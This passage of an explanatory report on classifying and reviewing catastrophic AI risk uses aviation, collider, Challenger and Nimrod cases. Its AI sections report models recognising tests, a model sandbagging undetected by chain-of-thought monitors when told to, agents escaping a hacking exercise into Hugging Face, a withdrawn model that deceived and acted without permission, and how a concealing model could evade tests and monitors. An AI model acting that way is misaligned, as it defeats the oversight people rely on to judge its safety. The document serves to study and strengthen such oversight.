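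Koessler and colleagues also object to ignoring probability. A model might be capable of mass harm while no malicious group can get hold of it, so rules based on possibility alone could be too restrictive. This objection would be strong if the top class meant a ban, but in consequence classification the class determines how closely outsiders examine the system. Evidence about probability, which the next section covers, still counts when somebody decides whether to go ahead.

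### The capability levels developers use

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues favour them for now because testers can measure an ability more easily than a risk. But a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to elicit more than the testers did. Capabilities can also be uneven, so a model that fails a general biology exam may still be good at the one step a terrorist needs. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

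Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2, and accepts this much more readily than Anthropic's claim that the model has not met the company's AI research threshold.

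That threshold can be met in two ways. A single model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress across models could double, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner writes that METR calculated from an unredacted company report that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A factor of 1.97 does not trigger the policy, although it is about as worrying as the factor of 2 that does.

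OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

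OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels are hard to compare. Anthropic's summary of its September system card reports strong cyber results for Mythos 5.1 but gives no cyber level to compare with OpenAI's. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Ayobami argues that functionally similar models could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. Under Meta's framework at the time, safeguards became compulsory only when a model had every ability that a threat scenario required, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when a model had only some of them.

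Developers also measured danger against different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum found that in mid-2025 Anthropic's initial assessments compared a model with what was possible in 2023, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assessed what it added to the tools already available. The second baseline moves as new tools are released, which can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten models in turn each raise the risk by 10% over the last, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise it to about 2.6 times its original level. Fixed baselines avoid this, though they can penalise a careful developer whose rivals have already released something equally dangerous.

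### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have preferred to classify AI systems by criteria that are easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Regulators can apply such a threshold before training ends, and Koessler and colleagues recommend it as a first filter. But it misses small models with unusually efficient designs, and it puts a model that tutors children in the same category as one that runs a company's network. Ayobami suggests letting regulators decide case by case on models somewhat below the threshold.

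California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a start-up with revenue of $400 million would be exempt from those duties even if its model were equally dangerous.

The same law also defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a human criminal supervised the model throughout might therefore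 fall outside the definition, even if it killed more than 50 people. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments aligned the law with California's definition.

Companies' own thresholds can be far higher. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues found that many other thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

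### How aviation uses severity

For each function on an aircraft, designers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked when it should not. The severity of that outcome determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously they must develop the software. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, expresses this rigor as the number of objectives the software must meet.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Software objectives |
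|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |

A catastrophic failure must be 10,000 times rarer than a major one. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part that fails. Someone other than the author must also verify 30 of the objectives for catastrophic failures, compared with 5 for major ones.

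A mistake in the classification weakens everything based on it. In aviation, designers can also take some account of the crew's response, so a failure that would destroy an aircraft if the pilots did nothing can still be classed as major rather than catastrophic if the designers expect the pilots to deal with it. In that respect, the method is more lenient than one that assumes every safeguard fails.

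### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger and more efficient engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, and in some manoeuvres they pushed the nose up and made the controls feel too light to meet the regulations. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

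Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres. Boeing did not class it as catastrophic, because the company assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

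The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If Boeing had assumed that the pilots would fail to respond, the function would have been rated catastrophic, and the rule against single faults would have prohibited this design. Indonesia's accident investigators noted in 2019 that the major rating also meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that trace component faults to their effects.

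MCAS then became much more powerful, but its class stayed the same. At first it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second kind of sensor confirmed that the aircraft was turning hard. In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the second-sensor requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again each time a pilot corrected it.

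Boeing had commercial reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. The House committee published a record from 2013 in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had promised one airline a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

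The FAA also let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. In 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function.

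On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The next morning another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault led to a safe landing one day and a crash the next, so the pilots' response was a much less reliable safeguard than Boeing had assumed.

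The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after take-off. That crew also switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the tail by hand, and when they restored the power MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days.

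The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had not adequately accounted for the many alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at once. The Indonesian investigators agreed that the assumptions were wrong but noted that these were consistent with industry guidelines, so the method was partly at fault. The House committee also blamed Boeing's concealment and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

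When the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, MCAS compared the readings from both sensors, activated only once each time the nose rose too high, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the controls. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency had checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them.

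### Classifying an invented developer

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer with annual revenue of $2 billion. Its newest model, Heron, is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Larkfield has not released Heron, but 300 of its engineers have been using it for six weeks to write code and to look for weaknesses in the company's own systems by attacking them. Heron's agents have internet access and some of the company's passwords.

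The classification applies to both the model and its internal deployment. Larkfield's analysts begin with three scenarios, using invented estimates. A faulty update written by Heron could shut down customers' systems for a day and cost them $200 million. An agent could escape from a hacking exercise and break into other companies, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The damage could reach $2 billion. A hostile group could steal Heron's weights and attack a power grid that serves 4 million people.

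The security team argues that it would notice a stray agent within minutes. The team may be right, but Boeing relied on the same kind of assumption about its pilots, so the analysts leave quick detection out of the classification. They also leave out Heron's training to refuse criminal requests, because a thief could remove it.

For the attack on the grid, tests suggest that Heron can shut down the utility's computers but cannot damage heavy equipment, so engineers could restore power by hand within two days. At one death per 100,000 people, the blackout would kill 40, and it would cost $3 billion. The deaths alone would put Heron in Class 2, but the financial damage puts it in Class 3. The internal deployment also reaches Class 3, because the escape scenario could cost $2 billion. Larkfield should have had an external audit and a board review before its engineers started using Heron, so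 it is already six weeks late.

A month later, an outside tester connects Heron to specialised software for industrial equipment and finds that it can overload transformers, which take months to replace. The blackout could now last three weeks. At 30 deaths per 100,000 people, it would kill 1,200. Heron moves to Class 4 because one assumption about what it could damage was wrong, although its weights and the estimated probability of an attack have not changed. The internal deployment also moves up, because the classification assumes the safeguards fail, and an agent with internet access could then reach the same grid.

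The other methods would have given a much weaker signal. If Larkfield put the chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm would be 0.12 deaths a year, which looks trivial on a matrix. A compute threshold would have covered Heron from the start, along with every other large model, and the tester's discovery would not have changed its classification.

### Whether every frontier model belongs in the top class

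One objection is that every frontier model would end up in Class 4, leaving reviewers with no way to set priorities. An early draft of the tailings standard had a similar problem because it put every dam in the top class by default.

For example, the credibility test lets analysts drop any scenario that depends on a new pathogen if good evidence shows that the model cannot help design one. But the most capable models will stay in the top class, because a model at CB-1 could help someone make a known weapon, and some known weapons could kill more than 1,000 people. Assuming safeguards fail, today's strongest models probably belong in Class 4, and placing them lower just to spread models across the scale would be misleading.

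Aviation has the same problem. A failure in any large airliner could kill everyone on board, so designers classify each function rather than the whole aircraft. A developer can likewise classify each of its deployments. A strong model with passwords and internet access needs more scrutiny than a small, weak one that answers billing questions, even if the same company runs both. Within the top class, reviewers can start with systems already in use and those whose failure would leave the least time to react.

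The number of systems is also manageable, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, but the pace of releases is harder to handle. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart, and auditors could hardly start from scratch each time. They could focus on what had changed since the last version, provided they also checked whether the old scenarios still held. This check matters because a list of changes can make a serious change look modest, as it would have with Boeing's change to MCAS in 2016.

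## Judging evidence about events too rare to observe

After reviewers classify a system, someone still has to decide whether it may run, and that decision depends partly on how likely the worst outcome is. Developers usually support a low estimate with test results or an argument. Both can look much stronger than they are when the outcome has never happened.

### What a clean test record can prove

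Suppose a tester puts an AI agent through n trials and it never escapes from its sandbox. If the true chance of an escape is p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know the largest p that still fits the clean record. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

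Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can rule out rates above about 1 in 100. The tester needs about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and three billion to show that it is below one in a billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the claim of 1 in 10,000.

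When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a 0% failure rate on a test it had built after the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. Twenty trials would be enough to show that Astra had improved on Sol, but twenty trials without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. A reviewer therefore has to ask how many trials OpenAI ran.

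The reviewer also has to ask how often the system will run. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks will fail about 100 times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day.

### Why tests of AI models support less than this

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester notices every failure. AI tests can violate all three assumptions. If a tester writes one scenario and rewords it 1,000 times, the model may treat every version alike, in which case the tester learns little more than from a single trial.

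Real use also differs from the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long-running tasks. A limited number of staff had used it and seen new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Running more trials of the old tests would not have revealed these problems.

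OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, seem to recognise some tests. Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. If a tester discards 41.1% of 30,000 clean trials for this reason, about 17,700 remain, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,900. The tester cannot know whether the model would have behaved just as well in the discarded trials if it had believed they were real. Discarding trials also doesn't help when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

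Testers often look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, so the result is not evidence that Astra does this unprompted. But it does make a clean monitoring record weaker evidence than it used to be. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

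Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because the model may learn to deceive more skilfully. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to tests that the developer kept out of training.

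Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. A few dozen bad results can justify cancelling a release, while even 30,000 good ones might not justify going ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to push ahead without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

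### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since nobody can run three billion trials, a claim of one in a billion has to come from an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability a decision-maker needs is

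P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case the experts analysed. The second covers the case in which they made a mistake.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the report's one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Because nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of error, making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

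The chance that an expert analysis contains a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Errors also occur in experiments where everyone knows the stakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

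If experts wrongly put a risk at one in a billion, they may have greatly underestimated it but can have overestimated it only slightly, whereas an error in a middling estimate could just as easily go either way. Ord and colleagues respond to the worry that the formula would forbid everything, since any argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails, and that for an act like dropping a pencil, disaster is no more likely than if one doesn't drop it.

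### The collider reviews

Physicists had to make arguments of this kind before they switched on two particle colliders. Critics feared that the collisions might create a black hole or "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

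An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety review. The review relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. That evidence is weak because, if planets were often destroyed, only people on the surviving ones would be around to collect it. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the review's conclusion held up.

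For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was black holes. Most physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this. In reply to the critics, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) first argued that several theories predict rapid evaporation. If those theories were wrong, they argued, a stable black hole made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, so matter would stop it and the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety after all. In case that argument failed too, they added that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers observe surviving for a very long time.

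Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk without giving a probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small cannot be the whole risk, because nobody can be that certain of having made no mistake.

Ord and colleagues praised the layers of the LHC safety argument but wanted more analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

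The physicists can fairly reply that most conceivable mistakes in their paper would not make black holes dangerous. An error in one layer of the argument would also leave the other layers intact, and the last relies more on observed stars than on untested theory. That makes a very low figure reasonable, though someone still had to argue for it. The LHC's years of operation without disaster can't settle how large the risk was, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

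### Challenger and the two estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, while managers went as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

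The managers had not derived their figure from experience. In one document, NASA reasoned that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1, which in effect turned a requirement into an estimate. The officer responsible for public safety during launches had instead counted past rocket failures and found 121 in almost 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

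Managers had also come to discount warning signs. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, so managers came to accept the erosion. When gas burned a third of the way through a ring, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all.

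On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold would stiffen the boosters' O-rings and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. The discussion had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link much easier to see. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

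Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, this record could rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 8. It was compatible with both the engineers' figure and the managers', so it gave the managers no reason to prefer their own. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

### How people build and challenge a safety case

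In several industries, an operator must set out its argument for safety so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The owner of the tank from the first section might begin by claiming that the tank can safely stand beside the town for the next five years. Engineers split this into smaller claims, for example that the wall will not corrode through, that the relief valve will open under pressure, and that a barrier will contain a leak. They support each claim with evidence, such as measurements of the wall, and explain why that evidence is enough. They also list their assumptions, because a case for five years and one chemical may not hold for ten years or a different chemical.

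A challenger then looks for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For example, the inspectors may have measured the wall only where their ladder reached. The engineers then have to take more measurements, narrow the claim or admit the remaining doubt. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "red" team argue that the system is dangerous, that a "blue" team assess it objectively, and that the two teams criticize each other's work over several rounds.

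*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The later arguments depend more on what a model would do when nobody is watching, which current tests measure least well.

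### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel touched a very hot pipe. For decades, the aircraft's design had left fuel too close to a source of ignition.

The Nimrod had a safety case that was supposed to find such hazards. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the fire, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. Neither the ministry's project team nor QinetiQ checked the safety case properly, but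 QinetiQ endorsed it.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. People who held this belief treated the safety case as a way to document it. He concluded that careful work would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Among other reforms, he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and readable, and having the people who operate the equipment write most of the content.

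The Nimrod safety case had all the outward signs of a good process, including a hazard list, an expert contractor and an independent sign-off. A reviewer who checked only for these would have passed it.

### Safety cases for AI training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should have to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI later adopted much of this idea for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear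 power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also call for tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run, but do not cover internal or public deployment.

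OpenAI's training safety guidelines include a safeguard against the complacency behind the Nimrod case. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. There must also be a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

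A single sceptic with a veto can therefore stop a run, which is much better than a majority vote. But the people with vetoes all belong to the same management and face the same launch dates. Mowshowitz wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that they would make a sufficient case for very advanced AI, partly because they rely on listing the dangers in advance.

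On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release. The company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm. By Ord and colleagues' reasoning, this helps most when the layers can fail independently. A model that hid its intentions could pass its behaviour tests and also evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, so those two layers could fail together. A network with no route to the internet would still contain such a model, unless the model found a gap in it.

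Good rules also depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that reform must change company culture as well as specific rules and laws. Haddon-Cave's account of the Nimrod supports his argument.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers want to replace broad claims about AI risk with explicit calculations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their success rate and the damage they caused. Human experts, and AI models simulating experts, linked these quantities to scores on hacking benchmarks.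 A computer then drew thousands of values from the range of each estimate to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Analysts at Larkfield, the invented developer, had put the chance of an attack on the power grid with stolen weights at 1 in 10,000 a year. They might have reached this by multiplying a 1 in 100 chance that someone steals Heron's weights, a 1 in 10 chance that the thief wants to attack a grid, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attack succeeds. If the true value of each is three times higher, the overall chance is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 370. The calculation doesn't show which figure is right, but it gives a reviewer three separate estimates to question. Nobody can test the overall figure directly, but security testers can check the first estimate by trying to steal the weights.

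Companies have been reluctant to publish estimates of their total risk. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote in the MIRI essay that they knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases to count and no comparable theory, so they rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously between experts. Nobody can check whose judgement is good, because a forecaster's record on ordinary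 events is a poor guide to their skill with extremely rare ones.

The surveys partly support this objection. The MIRI essay cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers often have to use imprecise, contested expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the estimates for AI are far from tiny, so nobody is asking society to make large sacrifices over a one-in-a-trillion risk. Even if the survey's lower figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000. According to the MIRI essay, the physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded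 3 in a million.

This reply shows that rough estimates can justify concern, but not that they are precise enough to set a legal limit. The Challenger engineers also had physical evidence about a particular part, which is much more than anyone has about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a law should not depend on whether the chance is 1% or 10%. Their objection is weaker for narrower estimates, such as how often an agent escapes from a sandbox, because testers can check those against results. They also favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible. Independent review can meet that standard because it may also catch ordinary failures.

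### Questions for Larkfield

In an invented example, Larkfield wants to keep using Heron internally. Its safety case puts the chance that an agent escapes and causes serious damage at one in a million a year. As evidence, it cites 6,000 sandbox trials without an escape and six weeks in which engineers gave Heron 180,000 tasks without a known incident.

A reviewer should first ask how many different situations the 6,000 trials cover. Larkfield answers that it ran 60 scenarios 100 times each. If the trials are independent, the upper bound is 1 in 2,000 per trial. But if Heron behaves the same way every time it sees a scenario, Larkfield effectively has only 60 trials, and the bound rises to about 1 in 20. The reviewer should also ask how often Heron seemed to recognise a test, and whether Larkfield had trained it on similar tests.

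The record of real use looks better, with an upper bound of 1 escape in 60,000 tasks, but that assumes someone would have noticed any escape. Larkfield tests this by staging escapes, and its monitors catch only half of them, which doubles the bound to 1 in 30,000. At the current pace, engineers will give Heron about 1.5 million tasks a year, so the evidence is compatible with up to 50 escapes a year. Most might be harmless, but Larkfield would need separate evidence to show that.

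Then the reviewer should ask what happens if the argument is wrong. If the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster that year, the risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Larkfield's figure. Larkfield may dispute both numbers, but it has to give reasons for better ones. It should also say who tried to refute the case, what they found and what changed as a result. If nothing changed, the reviewer should read the dissent in full.

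Finally, the reviewer should ask which test result would have made Larkfield stop using Heron, and whether anyone wrote it down before the tests began. Without a limit set in advance, managers can decide that each new warning sign is acceptable, as NASA's managers did with the eroded O-rings. While Larkfield works on its answers, it can take away Heron's internet access and passwords, which would reduce the danger whatever the true probability is.

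## Setting up a review board and giving it authority

A reviewer has found gaps in the safety case for Heron, a model from the invented developer Larkfield. Somebody now has to decide whether the gaps are serious enough to stop the work. An independent review board can judge that decision, but its usefulness depends on who can dismiss its members, what they are allowed to see and whether anyone has to respond to them.

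### Directors and outsiders

Some safety boards are committees of a company's own directors. Directors can replace the chief executive and routinely see internal papers, but they normally owe their duty to the company, and many have a financial interest in it. Outside experts have no such stake, but they have no power unless the company or the law grants it. Samarco's review board at the Fundão dam, for example, had no power.

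A review board's power is much easier to enforce if it is written into the company's charter, or attached to a special class of shares, than if it is only promised in a contract. If a company breaks a contract to obey the board, a court will usually award compensation rather than force the company to comply.

### The reactor committee

In 1956 scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission reviewed plans for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. They reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued the construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the group a statutory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The law required the committee to review every application to build or run a power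 reactor, and required its reports to be public. Fermi 1 had a partial meltdown in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

The committee has up to 15 part-time members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now appoints for four-year terms. It can't refuse a licence, but its advice has changed reactor designs. In the 1960s its members worried that a molten core could break through the containment building, and their pressure helped bring about stronger emergency cooling. Members who disagree with a report can attach their own comments, and the regulator's staff reply in writing.

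In the committee's worst failure, nobody followed up when one member, Jesse Ebersole, asked in 1977 whether a water-level gauge on a planned reactor could mislead operators after a small leak. No warning reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 they trusted a high reading and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted to keep the committee part-time to protect its independence, but to give it more staff and the right to demand a formal response.

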